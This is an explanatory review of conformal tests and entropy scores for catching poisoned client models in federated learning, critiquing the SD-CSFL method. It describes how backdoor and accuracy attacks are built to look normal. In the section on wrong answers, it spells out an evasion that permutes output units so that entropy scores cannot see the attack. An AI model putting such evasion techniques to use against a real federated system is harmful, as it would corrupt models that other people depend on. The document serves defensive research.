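# Conformal prediction and nonconformity scores for detecting malicious updates in federated learning

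## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the conformal test

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. A central server sends a model to many clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains its copy on its own data and sends the result back, and the server averages the results into a new model. The server accepts these results largely on trust, so a malicious client can return a model designed to do damage, which security researchers call poisoning.

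One defence is to score how unusual each returned model looks and leave the most unusual ones out of the average. Choosing the cut-off is hard because honest clients can look unusual too. With conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that derives error guarantees from rankings, the server ranks each new score among the scores of clients it trusts and rejects the client only if its score ranks near the extreme. The most direct published example is *SD-CSFL*, a paper by Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues for the 2026 Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision (WACV). Their method combines a score that uses entropy (roughly, how undecided a model's predictions are), synthetic images on which the server computes the score, and cut-offs at fixed percentiles of all clients' scores in the current round.

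### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm. At the start of round t the server picks a random subset of clients and sends each of them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers wₜ. Client k runs a few passes of gradient descent over its own mₖ training examples and returns the changed list, wₖ. If the chosen clients hold m examples between them, the server computes

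wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (mₖ / m) · wₖ

and the next round starts from wₜ₊₁. A client may just as well send the difference wₖ − wₜ, since the server knows wₜ. The term "client update" covers both.

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging neural networks parameter by parameter gives a useful model. They used pairs of digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the two networks started from different random values, but when they started from the same values, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every client in a round starts from the same wₜ. The shared starting point also helps a detector, because the honest models in a round have all moved a fairly short way from it and so can be compared.

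Alharbi and colleagues simplify the formula and give all clients equal weight. Their experiments use 30 clients, so an attacker who wants to shift the average by some amount has to shift its own model by thirty times as much. Early backdoor attacks did roughly that. Fang and Chen (2023) point out in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* that such rescaling makes the malicious update look very different from the others, so anomaly detection catches it more easily. Newer attacks try to use less rescaling.

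The server can't inspect the training data because the purpose of federated learning is to keep that data away from it. McMahan and colleagues had in mind the photos people take and everything they type on a phone, including passwords. The server receives a trained model and, as Fang and Chen stress, no information about how the client trained it. Even the updates can leak private information. For a simple model that counts words, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. Designers therefore have a privacy reason to show the server less, and McMahan and colleagues even suggest that clients could send updates without metadata that identifies them. A detector that scores clients one at a time limits how much can be hidden, since it needs each model separately, and tracking past offenders also requires a record of which client sent which model.

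The server can always run a model wₖ on inputs it chooses, and the scores discussed here are computed from the outputs.

### Uneven data

If training examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's data would look like a smaller version of the whole dataset. Statisticians call such data IID, for independent and identically distributed. Real clients' data are not IID. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes sampling in two steps, first drawing a client i from the population of clients and then drawing an example from that client's own distribution Pᵢ. Data are non-IID when Pᵢ differs from client to client.

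Researchers mostly work with benchmark datasets that aren't already divided among clients, so they have to create the unevenness themselves. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (October 2026) lists the Dirichlet distribution among the most widely used tools for doing so. Each client gets its own draw from the distribution, which is a set of class proportions that add up to one, for example 70% cats, 20% trucks and 10% frogs. A single number, *a*, controls how lopsided the draws are. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) explains that all clients have the same mix as *a* approaches infinity, and each client holds a single class as *a* approaches zero.

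The same value of a can describe different degrees of class imbalance. The 2019 visual-classification paper divides a among the classes, so with ten classes and a = 0.5 each class gets a parameter of 0.05. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full 0.5. If a client has an even mix of ten classes, two random examples from it share a class 10% of the time. At a = 0.5, calculating from the Dirichlet's moments, this rises to 70% under the first convention and 25% under the second. At a = 0.9 the figures are 57% and 19%. Alharbi and colleagues test at both values, calling 0.5 highly skewed and 0.9 moderate, but don't specify the convention, so it's hard to tell how severe their conditions were.

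An honest client trained only on cats and trucks will return an unusual model. Many older defences drop or down-weight models that lie far from the rest, and Fang and Chen note that these defences usually assume IID data. When honest clients differ a lot, a model's distance from the rest is weaker evidence of an attack.

### Two kinds of attack

Some attackers want to ruin the model's accuracy, and others want to plant a backdoor. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) defines a backdoor as a corruption that leaves the model performing well on its main task, so its accuracy looks normal, but makes it misbehave under specific conditions, such as a small change to an image. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, consider ruining accuracy less interesting for the attacker, because it brings no lasting benefit and the server will notice the poor accuracy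 and can start blocking clients.

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) introduced inner product manipulation, one of two attacks on accuracy that matter here. Gradient descent makes progress only if the combined update points broadly the same way as the true gradient, so that their inner product is not negative. The attackers make it negative by sending vectors that point the opposite way. In the paper's toy example, which has a single parameter, three honest workers report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers report −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, so a server that takes the median to resist outliers still steps in the wrong direction.

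"A Little Is Enough", by Baruch and colleagues, describes an attack that makes small changes to many parameters. The attackers use their own data to estimate each parameter's mean and standard deviation across workers, then all report the same value a modest distance from the mean. The distance they can use depends on how many attackers there are. With 24 attackers among 50 workers, they need only two honest workers further out than themselves to control the median, which allows a shift of 1.75 standard deviations if the values are normally distributed. In the experiments, corrupting 20% of the workers was enough to degrade an image classifier's accuracy by 50%. The same method can plant backdoors, so the two kinds of attack differ in their goals but may use the same technique.

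Alharbi and colleagues test against both attacks but describe them differently from the original papers. In their appendix, they write that inner product manipulation keeps the malicious gradient aligned with the true one, which is the reverse of Xie and colleagues' definition. In their main text, they describe "A Little Is Enough" as an injection of high-variance noise. The code they ran may not match the original attacks, so their results on these two may not apply to the originals.

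The basic recipe for a backdoor, in Fang and Chen's account, is a training loss with three terms. One rewards correct answers on clean data, another rewards the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger pattern is present, and the last penalises distance from the global model, so that the update looks ordinary. The three backdoor attacks in the SD-CSFL experiments all refine this:

- *A3FL* adapts the trigger to the way the global model changes during training. The attacker tunes it to keep working even in the worst case, where the global model is trained directly to unlearn it.
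- F3BA, which is Fang and Chen's own attack, picks a small share of the weights that matter least to the normal task (1% is usually enough) and flips their signs so that the trigger produces a strong reaction inside the network. It fits the trigger pattern to the model at the same time, and a further bout of ordinary training brings the update closer to the honest ones.
- CerP, from Lyu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning with Cerberus*, has several malicious clients collude. They tune the trigger jointly and limit how far each poisoned model moves, to keep it near what a clean model would have been.

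Most of these attacks are designed to stay close to honest behaviour and to get past existing defences. *A3FL* reports experiments against twelve defences, and Lyu and colleagues report experiments against thirteen. A detector that looks for unusual models therefore faces attackers who have already worked to make their models look normal, at least by the measures that earlier defences used.

### The conformal test

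Suppose the server has scores from n clients that it has good reason to think honest. These are the reference scores. Another client now sends a model, the server computes its score s, and larger scores mean stranger models. The conformal p-value of the new client is

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as large as s) / (n + 1)

The value p is the share of all n + 1 scores, including the new one, that are at least as extreme as the new one. The server fixes a level α in advance, say 0.05, and flags the client if p is α or less. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula with the inequality reversed, because its outliers have small scores.

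The guarantee requires only exchangeability, which means that if the new client is honest, its score and the reference scores are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from a single distribution of any shape satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool.

Given exchangeability, an honest client gets p ≤ α with probability at most α. The proof uses only the scores' ranks. A score's rank is the number of the n + 1 scores that are at least as large as it, including itself. The new client's p-value is its score's rank divided by n + 1. Let k be the largest whole number not above α(n + 1). The server flags the new client exactly when its score's rank is k or less.

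At most k of the n + 1 scores can have a rank of k or less, with or without ties. This is because every score in that group is at least as large as the group's smallest, so every one counts towards the smallest score's rank, which is itself at most k. Exchangeability gives each of the n + 1 scores the same chance of belonging to the group. Those chances add up to the group's expected size, which is at most k, so the new client's score belongs to the group with probability at most k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

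When n = 19 and α = 0.05, we have α(n + 1) = 1, so the server flags a client only if its score is larger than all 19 reference scores. An honest client's score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks (leaving ties aside), so the server flags it with probability 1/20. If at least one reference score is as large as the client's, p is at least 2/20 = 0.10 and the client passes. With 18 references, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or about 0.053, so a test at the 5% level can never flag anyone. A test at the 1% level requires at least 99 references.

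Exchangeability can be plausible even when clients hold very different data. In the two-draw picture above, the server picks clients at random from one population. Each client's peculiarities are part of the draw, so the scores are exchangeable however much the data differ. The assumption fails when the reference clients differ systematically from the new one. For example, McMahan and colleagues point out that speakers of American and British English will tend to plug in their phones, and so become available for training, at different times of day. References gathered at one hour may therefore be a poor guide to honest clients at another. References from an earlier round may also be a poor guide, because the global model has changed since.

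Bates and colleagues emphasise that the guarantee on the probability of a false alarm holds on average over the draw of the reference scores, but a server usually has only one set of them. If the scores are independent and continuous and n = 19, there is a probability of 0.9 to the power 19, about 13.5%, that the largest reference score is so low that over 10% of honest clients exceed it. Roughly one server in seven would therefore raise false alarms at more than twice the intended rate of 5%, and its operator would not know.

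### What the test leaves open

The result limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that attackers will be detected, since the proof doesn't involve malicious clients. The guarantee would hold even if the server ignored the models and gave each client a random score, which would flag about 5% of honest clients and about 5% of attackers. Any ability a conformal detector has to catch attackers therefore comes from the score and can only be established by experiment.

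Evaluations therefore need two rates. The false-positive rate is the share of honest clients that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of malicious clients that it flags. Alharbi and colleagues also report F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged clients that really are malicious. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × (malicious clients flagged) / (2 × malicious clients flagged + honest clients flagged + malicious clients missed)

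and it runs from 0 to 1. F1 depends on how many attackers there are, which the two rates by themselves do not. Suppose 12 of 30 clients are malicious and a detector flags all 12 along with 3 of the 18 honest ones. Its detection rate is 100%, its false-positive rate is about 17% and its F1 is 24/27, or 0.89. If only 3 of the 30 are malicious and both rates stay the same, the detector flags 4 or 5 honest clients on average for 3 attackers, and F1 drops to about 0.57. A high F1 in a test with many attackers says little about a deployment with few.

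### Prediction sets and client tests

The ranking argument predates its use in federated learning. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out conformal prediction in a 2005 book, and Laxhammar and Falkman developed conformal anomaly detection from around 2010, with ship movements as an early application. Bates and colleagues later worked out the effect of using one set of references for many tests at once.

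Most people who know conformal prediction know it as a way of putting error bars on a classifier. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on conformal methods for generative design, describes the p-value used for this. Given an input with an unknown label, the method scores how badly the input fits each possible label y and ranks that score against scores from examples with known labels, which gives a p-value p(y). It then keeps every label whose p-value exceeds α. By the same argument as above, it excludes the true label with probability at most α, so the remaining set, perhaps "cat or dog", contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. According to Alharbi and colleagues, earlier conformal work in federated learning dealt with this kind of uncertainty.

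Detecting malicious clients means ranking whole models to test whether each sender belongs with the honest ones, so each data point is a client. In ordinary conformal prediction, the calibration examples are the reference sample, and adding more makes the test finer. Here the server uses the calibration images only to score each client. Alharbi and colleagues use 14,523 synthetic images for their ten-class task and 30 clients. More images may make each client's score steadier, but they don't increase n, which counts clients. With 24 honest clients as references, no p-value can fall below 1/25, however many images the server generates.

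## Scoring a client's model by the entropy of its predictions

A conformal test can rank clients by any number that the server can compute from their models. Alharbi and colleagues use the average entropy of a model's predictions on the calibration images. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the possible classes, so a high score means that the model is undecided about many images. The score is easy to use because the images need no labels, but it has a serious weakness, which is that it can't distinguish a model that is confident and correct from one that is confident and wrong.

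### From outputs to a score

For each image, a classifier with K classes produces K raw outputs, z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into positive probabilities that add up to one:

Pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σₗ exp(zₗ)

The entropy of the prediction for image j is

Hⱼ = −Σₖ Pⱼₖ log Pⱼₖ

where log is the natural logarithm. The server averages Hⱼ over the images in a batch and then averages the batch means. The result is the client's nonconformity score for the round. If all batches are the same size, it equals the plain average over all images. If the last batch is smaller, its images count for slightly more. With 14,523 images in batches of 64, the last batch would hold 59 images, each with about 8% more weight than the others, which is too little to matter.

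One of the two datasets in the SD-CSFL experiments is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.91 to "cat" and 0.01 to each of the nine other classes. The cat term contributes 0.09 to the entropy and the other nine contribute 0.41, which gives a total of 0.50. A second model assigns 0.28 to "cat" and 0.08 to each of the others. Its top answer is the same, but its entropy is 2.17. Entropy is highest when all K classes are equally likely, and its maximum is log K, or log 10 = 2.30 for CIFAR-10. For the other dataset, which covers 525 species of bird, the maximum is log 525 = 6.26. A score of 1.5 is therefore 65% of the maximum on one task and 24% on the other. This doesn't affect rankings within a task, but an operator can't carry a fixed cut-off from one task to another.

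Confidence also depends on the size of the raw outputs. If we double every output in the first example, the model still answers "cat", but with a probability of 0.999 and an entropy of 0.01. Longer training often enlarges the outputs, so two honest clients with equally accurate models can get quite different scores.

The average does not show how the entropy is distributed over the images. A ten-class model scores 0.50 if every prediction has an entropy of 0.50, but also if 78% of its predictions have zero entropy and the rest give all ten classes equal probability. An attack that changes predictions on only a few images therefore has little effect on the score.

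The scores also depend on how the server runs the models. *Robust Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Malicious Attacks* (Alharbi, 2025), a doctoral thesis that describes SD-CSFL at greater length, specifies networks with dropout and batch normalisation. Dropout disables random parts of a network during training. The server has to turn it off for scoring, or the same model will get a different score each time. Batch normalisation rescales signals inside the network, using either statistics stored during the client's training or fresh ones from the calibration batch. The two can give different predictions, so the server needs to use the same option for every client.

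### How attacks could raise entropy

Entropy works best against attacks that wreck the model. The main precedent for SD-CSFL's score is *Sageflow* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2021), which computed the same average entropy on a small public dataset and discarded every model above a fixed threshold. In its test of model poisoning, the malicious devices multiplied all their weights by −0.1 before sending them. This weakens the signal roughly tenfold at each layer, so the raw outputs end up close to zero. Softmax then turns them into nearly equal probabilities, which brings the entropy close to its maximum.

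With 20% of the participating devices malicious, plain averaging ended at 10.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as random guessing. Sageflow, which combines the entropy filter with a loss-based defence, reached 65.47%. The entropy filter did well against this attack, which is close to the easiest case for it because the attack makes the model guess at random.

Alharbi's thesis mentions Sageflow as an earlier defence that depends on trusted proxy data, but the WACV paper doesn't cite it. Sageflow and SD-CSFL use the same scoring formula. SD-CSFL adds synthetic images, percentile thresholds and the rejection of low scores as well as high ones.

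Alharbi and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the "A Little Is Enough" attack, although it is built to stay within the variation among honest clients, as their own problem definition and the thesis both acknowledge. They treat the attack as high-variance noise and argue that it pushes predictions towards uniform and the score towards log K, so the attacker inevitably exceeds the upper threshold.

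The published scores don't support the argument about uniform predictions either. A uniform prediction over ten classes has an entropy of log 10, or about 2.3. In Alharbi and colleagues' plot of client scores under this attack, the vertical axis ends at 0.7, which is about the entropy of an even split between two classes. The attack therefore didn't bring these models' predictions close to uniform.

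A better reason to think this attack could affect the outputs is that its many small shifts can together change a prediction substantially, even if each stays within the honest range. A score based on outputs could detect this when a comparison of individual parameters would not. However, we can't infer from this whether entropy will go up or down, or by how much, so it is only a reason to run the experiment.

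The case for detecting inner product manipulation is even weaker. Alharbi and colleagues write that this attack has little effect on predicted probabilities and that the scores often fall between the two thresholds. They expect the biased gradients to push some scores past a threshold, but don't derive this. In the original attack, the malicious update is a negative multiple of the honest average. If the multiple is small, the client returns nearly the same model it received, moved slightly in the direction opposite to the honest average. Its predictions will then resemble those of the last global model, and there is no obvious reason for their entropy to be extreme.

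### Backdoors and the clean task

Alharbi and colleagues argue that a backdoored model gets a higher score because the losses for the clean task and the backdoor task pull its parameters in different directions, leaving the model less certain about clean images.

Poisoning could raise the entropy of a client's predictions while its network can't yet recognise the trigger. In the experiments, malicious clients put the trigger on half of their local data. To such a network, similar pictures of cats are labelled "cat" half the time and with the attacker's chosen class the other half. The best it can do is give each label a probability of 0.5, for an entropy of 0.69. If the attacker poisons only 5% of the images, the same reasoning gives an entropy of 0.20, so the attack is harder to detect.

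But a backdoor only works if the network recognises the trigger, and once it does, the conflict largely disappears. The network can confidently predict "cat" when the trigger is absent and the attacker's label when it is present, because confidence lowers the loss in both cases. The clearest traces should therefore come from backdoors that the client's model has learned badly, or from networks too small to learn both tasks well. F3BA also limits the conflict in advance by changing only the weights that matter least to the normal task.

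Alharbi and colleagues report higher scores for backdoored models than for honest ones under all three of their backdoor attacks. This is evidence of an effect in their setting, but it doesn't show that gradient conflict is the cause. Malicious clients also train on fewer clean images than honest clients do, and this alone could make their models less certain.

Park and colleagues had mixed results against backdoors. When the attackers enlarged their updates to dominate the average, Sageflow kept the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 2.14%, compared with 98.07% under plain averaging. When the attackers didn't enlarge their updates, Park and colleagues report only that Sageflow can slow down the poisoning of the global model. The second result is more relevant to newer attacks, which avoid heavy rescaling, and it suggests that entropy, even combined with loss, may not be enough to stop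 them.

### Why low scores count too

Sageflow rejects only models with high entropy, while SD-CSFL also rejects those with unusually low entropy. An attacker can damage the global model by sending a model that labels every image "frog" with near certainty. Its entropy is close to zero, so it passes any test that rejects only high entropy. Park and colleagues acknowledge that Sageflow's entropy filter fails when an attacker biases the model towards specific classes. Setting a minimum entropy can catch such a model, provided that honest models aren't almost as confident.

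Skewed data can move an honest client's score into either tail. A model trained only on cats and trucks can learn to predict those two classes with high confidence, and may do so for other images as well, which would lower its score. Or its predictions may be uncertain for every kind of image missing from its training data, which would raise its score.

A two-sided test also needs more reference clients. To keep the overall false-positive rate at α, the server can test each tail at α/2. At α = 0.05, the smallest possible one-sided p-value must be at most 0.025, which requires at least 39 reference scores, compared with 19 for a one-sided test. Whether the lower tail is worth testing depends on the attacks. Alharbi and colleagues expect four of their five attacks to raise entropy and say that inner product manipulation may move it either way. If attacks in practice only raise entropy, the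 lower-tail test will flag only honest clients.

### Wrong answers and hidden triggers

Entropy is a sum over classes, and the order of the terms makes no difference. If we swap the probabilities of "cat" and "dog", the entropy stays exactly the same. A model that is confidently wrong therefore scores the same as one that is confidently right. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and it does tell them apart:

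| Prediction for a picture of a cat | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" 0.91, every other class 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| "dog" 0.91, every other class 0.01 | 0.50 | 4.61 |
| every class 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

An attacker can exploit this without knowing the calibration images. It trains an honest model and reorders the units of the last layer, so that the output for "cat" appears under "dog", the output for "dog" under "frog", and so on. The model is now wrong about nearly everything it used to get right, but its entropy on every image is unchanged. It therefore gets the same score as the honest model, and the server flags the attacker no more often than it would flag a client that submitted the honest model, whatever calibration images or threshold it uses.

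Label flipping, which is common in the literature, is a less deliberate version of this attack. A malicious client changes the labels of its training data and then trains normally. Park and colleagues tested this by changing each label i to i + 1. On Fashion-MNIST, a ten-class dataset of clothing images, malicious and honest devices had similar entropies, but the malicious ones had clearly higher losses. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of participating devices malicious, plain averaging reached 58.02% accuracy and Sageflow reached 64.46%. Label flipping did much less damage than multiplying the weights by −0.1, but an entropy test alone would have let the malicious models through.

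None of the five attacks in the SD-CSFL experiments is label flipping, so we don't know how SD-CSFL would perform against it in practice, but the mathematics gives little reason to expect it to do well. Alharbi does use label flipping elsewhere in the thesis, to test an earlier defence that clusters clients by the similarity of their models.

Entropy scoring can also miss backdoors, because the calibration images don't contain the attacker's trigger and so don't activate the malicious behaviour. The server can only detect side effects on clean images, and a careful attacker trains the model to keep these small. Under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors provably escape all such testing. Even if the server guessed the trigger, entropy wouldn't be a good guide. A successful backdoor gives the attacker's answer with high confidence, so the prediction would have low entropy, much like a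 correct prediction for an easy image.

### Adding the loss

The −0.1 attack is one reason for a server to score models by entropy instead of loss, even though loss separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a loss of 2.30 on every image. An honest client in the Sageflow experiments held just two classes, and early in training its model could be confidently wrong about the other eight. As the table shows, a confident mistake can have a loss of 4.61, twice that of a uniform guess. An honest model can therefore have a higher loss than one ruined by the attack. Park and colleagues found that loss did not separate honest models from malicious ones under this attack. Zeno+, an earlier defence that filters models by their loss, ended at 10.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than plain averaging.

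Sageflow uses both entropy and loss. It first discards models with high entropy. It then weights each remaining model by the size of the client's dataset divided by the model's loss on the public data, with the loss raised to a power that the operator chooses. A power of zero ignores the loss, and larger powers penalise high-loss models more. A high loss reduces a client's influence without excluding the client, which is gentler on honest clients with unusual data but also leaves an attacker some influence.

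A conformal detector could also combine the two measures by testing entropy and loss separately, each at level α/2, and flagging a client that fails either test. An honest client would be flagged with probability at most α, the sum of the two error rates. The reordered model would stand out for its loss and the uniform guesser for its entropy. If the entropy test is two-sided, the server has to divide the error rate further and needs more reference clients.

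To use loss, the server needs labelled images from the same classes as the clients' task. Park and colleagues gave the server 2% of the training data, sampled uniformly, which for CIFAR-10 means 1,000 labelled images like those held by the clients. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), a survey with its own benchmark, ran Sageflow with photographs of house numbers as the public data. It reports results for two datasets of handwritten digits but none for CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, probably because digit labels can't be used to measure how well a model recognises trucks or shirts. The server could still have computed entropy on the same photographs, although it is unclear what high entropy would mean for an image that belongs to none of the model's classes.

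The server can also average the predicted probabilities over a balanced set of unlabeled images and take the entropy of that average. An accurate ten-class model makes confident predictions that vary across images, so the average is close to uniform and its entropy is close to 2.30. A model that always predicts "frog" has an entropy near zero by this measure too, which distinguishes it from an accurate model with very confident predictions. Self-driven entropy aggregation, a method from 2024, uses both the entropy of single predictions and the entropy of their average. It weights the clients so that the combined model is confident about single images but its predictions vary over a batch. The entropy of the average doesn't help with permuted labels, however, and an honest client whose model only ever predicts "cat" or "truck" can't score above log 2 = 0.69 on it.

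### Scores computed from clients' own data

Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense*, avoid the need for public images by having each client compute a confidence score on its own training data. For an example with loss L, the score is

c = exp(−W(½ · max(−2/e, (L − log K) / λ)))

where W is the Lambert function, which reverses x·eˣ, and λ is a constant that controls how strongly the score responds to the loss. The formula looks forbidding but behaves simply. A loss of log K, which is what a uniform guess would give, results in a confidence of exactly 1. Lower losses give higher values, up to a maximum of e, or about 2.72, and higher losses give values below 1. With λ = 1, the three predictions in the table would get confidences of 2.72, 0.54 and 1. So despite its name, this score penalises a confident mistake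 more than an undecided prediction, because it is really a measure of loss.

Each client averages these values over its data and uploads the average with its model. The server rescales the averages to between 0 and 1, splits them into two clusters and discards the clients in the lower cluster. Li and colleagues tested this with 50 clients on CIFAR-10. Against the "A Little Is Enough" attack, with attackers who knew the honest gradients, their method reached 69.67% accuracy when 25% of clients were malicious, 64.44% at 50% and 56.75% at 75%. Plain averaging reached 49.84%, 12.94% and 10.56% at the same proportions.

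These results are impressive, especially with a malicious majority, but they depend on attackers reporting their own scores truthfully. In the model-poisoning experiments, the scores came from running each model on the client's local training data before the upload. A real attacker could skip this step and upload a score typical of an honest client. Even a truthful score can fail to reveal an attack. The data-poisoning attack in these experiments assigned labels at random, which makes them hard to learn and keeps the loss high. A client that consistently relabelled cats as dogs could learn its false labels well and report a low loss on them.

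Splitting the clients into two clusters also discards at least one honest client in every round without attackers, because the algorithm always finds a lower cluster unless all the scores are identical. With only a few clients, a conformal test at a 5% level would discard no one in most of these rounds, and its false-positive rate would have a known limit for any number of clients.

Conformal prediction can itself supply a score, because the interval it puts around each prediction is wide if a client's earlier predictions were often far from the true labels. A server can drop a client in any round in which that client's intervals are more than 5% wider than the average across clients. A test on eleven datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, used three clients and replaced one client's data with random arrays. The corrupted client reduced accuracy by almost 10% on average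 without the rule and by under 2% with it. On images of colorectal tissue, the loss without the rule was about 47%. When all three clients were honest, the rule changed accuracy by less than 1%.

Interval width was a useful signal even when accuracy barely changed. On a dataset of skin lesions, the corrupted client lowered accuracy by only about 3%, but the interval width rose by 0.39 and the share of true labels inside the intervals fell by 0.28. Still, random arrays are much easier to detect than a model built to look normal, and one bad client out of three is a narrow test. The 5% margin also came from preliminary runs, not from ranking honest clients' scores, so the rule doesn't inherit the conformal limit on false alarms even though it uses conformal intervals.

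## Choosing and balancing the calibration images

The choice of calibration images affects how well the entropy scores separate attackers from honest clients. It doesn't affect how many scores the server has to rank, because the server uses the images only to score clients. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, SD-CSFL has at most 30 scores, even with 14,523 images.

More images make each score less noisy. Suppose a model's entropy varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the images are a random sample, the standard error of the average is about 0.016 with 1,000 images and about 0.004 with 14,523. If honest clients' scores typically differ by 0.1, either sample is large enough. In the thesis, Alharbi acknowledges that scoring every client on a large image set could require too much computation when there are many clients, so a server with thousands of them might do better with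 fewer images.

If honest clients are exchangeable, the limit on false alarms holds for any fixed set of images, as long as the server runs the same calculation on every model. It would hold even for images of random noise, although the test might then catch no attackers.

The guarantee can fail if the calibration images are easier for the reference clients' models than for other honest models. Suppose 20 trusted hospitals serve as references and also donate some of their training scans as calibration images. Their models, already trained on these scans, will probably be more confident about them than other honest models are. A new honest hospital's model will then look unusually uncertain, and the server will flag such hospitals more often than the level α allows. To avoid this, the server should use images that no client has trained on.

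Synthetic data can also be used to enlarge the calibration set. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) adds many synthetic examples to a small set of real calibration examples, which play the role of the reference clients here. The equivalent in federated learning, which SD-CSFL doesn't do, would be to train extra models on synthetic datasets and count them as honest clients. That could raise n well above 30, but the ordinary guarantee would no longer apply if the synthetic clients differed from real ones.

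### Real, public and synthetic images

The obvious choice for calibration is real images of the same kind as the clients' data. Researchers working with a benchmark can set some aside, but in a real deployment such images are the clients' private data. If the server asks clients for samples anyway, malicious clients can send poisoned ones.

Public data avoid both problems. Morafah, Chang and colleagues (2024) argue for using them in *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels*, where the server tests each client's model on clean labelled images to exclude clients whose labels are poor. They point out that bodies such as the World Health Organization maintain public datasets, and that a server can pay people to label more data. In their experiments, a validation set 1–5% as large as the clients' combined data was enough for significant improvements. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images,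 that would be 500 to 2,500 images. But public images have to suit the task, and attackers can download them too.

According to *GuardFed* (2025), collecting a large enough validation set on one server is often infeasible. Its method starts from a few existing samples and generates more with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that represents the distribution of each column in a table separately from how the columns depend on each other. The server can reuse the resulting set throughout training. The method suits tables of ages and incomes better than photographs, and if the original samples leave out some kinds of people, the generated ones probably will too.

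A server can also generate data from earlier global models. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), the server saves the global models from the early rounds and uses them to construct a synthetic dataset. The goal is for a network trained on this dataset to perform about as well as one trained on all the clients' real data. The synthetic data should be closer to the clients' data than images from an unrelated source. However, any attackers who took part in the early rounds helped shape the models used to construct the dataset, and the more closely it imitates the clients' data, the more it might reveal about that data.

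Alharbi and colleagues describe their work as the first to use synthetic data as a trusted calibration source for defending federated learning. That claim looks too broad. *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) appeared several months before Alharbi's thesis and also generates synthetic data on the server to check client updates without an external dataset. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce data that another can't distinguish from real data.

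### Images from text prompts

SD-CSFL generates its calibration images from text, so the server needs neither client data nor a client's model. Alharbi and colleagues describe three steps in their appendix. First, ChatGPT-3.5 helps compile a list of attributes for the task, which for birds includes species, feather colours and surroundings. Randomly chosen attributes then go into a prompt, such as one describing a green parrot on a wooden branch in a forest. Finally, Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model, generates the picture. The random choice of attributes and the randomness of the image generator both add variety.

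The experiments use 14,523 such images for CIFAR-10 and 20,475 for the 525 bird species. According to the appendix, both sets come from *Multi-Armed Bandit Approach for Optimizing Training on Synthetic Data* (2024), an earlier paper about training models on synthetic images. It shares two authors with SD-CSFL.

The main paper describes the images as stylised, with prompts for "non-photorealistic" pictures and "bold brushstrokes", but its appendix describes them as photorealistic. Anyone reproducing the method should check the released images rather than rely on either description.

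The difference matters because Alharbi and colleagues argue that a somewhat abstract, stylised look keeps the class recognisable while making entropy more sensitive to tampering, so that honest models get stable scores and malicious ones get irregular scores. This is possible, but an honest model trained only on photographs might also get irregular scores on paintings. Testing the argument would require comparing stylised and photorealistic synthetic images of the same classes, which the paper does not do. Style may also matter less for CIFAR-10 than for the birds, because CIFAR-10's photographs are only 32 pixels wide and much of the brushwork would disappear at that size.

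### Giving each class equal weight

If the calibration set contains far more cats than trucks, the average entropy mostly reflects how a model handles cats. Alharbi and colleagues correct for this by stratification, which here means sampling the images so that all classes are about equally represented. They give every image in class k a sampling weight of 1/cₖ, where cₖ is the number of images in that class. Each class then has a total weight of cₖ × 1/cₖ = 1, so a draw is equally likely to come from any class.

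Consider two classes from a ten-class task, with 900 images of cats and 100 of trucks. A client's model has a mean entropy of 0.2 on the cats and 1.2 on the trucks. The plain average is

(900 × 0.2 + 100 × 1.2) / 1,000 = 0.30

and the balanced average is

(0.2 + 1.2) / 2 = 0.70

Balancing makes a difference when clients lack different classes. If it raised every client's score from 0.30 to 0.70, the ranking would stay the same and balancing would achieve nothing. But suppose the model above comes from an honest client with no trucks in its data. A second honest client has trucks but no cats, and its model has an entropy of 1.2 on cats and 0.2 on trucks, so its plain average is 1.10. The two clients have equally narrow data, but the first scores 0.30 and the second 1.10 because the server has more pictures of cats. With balanced classes, both score 0.70.

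Suppose this example also includes an attacker whose model has an entropy of 0.9 on both classes, so its score is 0.90 with either average. This score falls between the two honest scores when they are computed with the plain average, so it looks unremarkable, but it is higher than both when they are computed with the balanced average. Balancing can therefore improve detection by removing a source of variation among honest clients.

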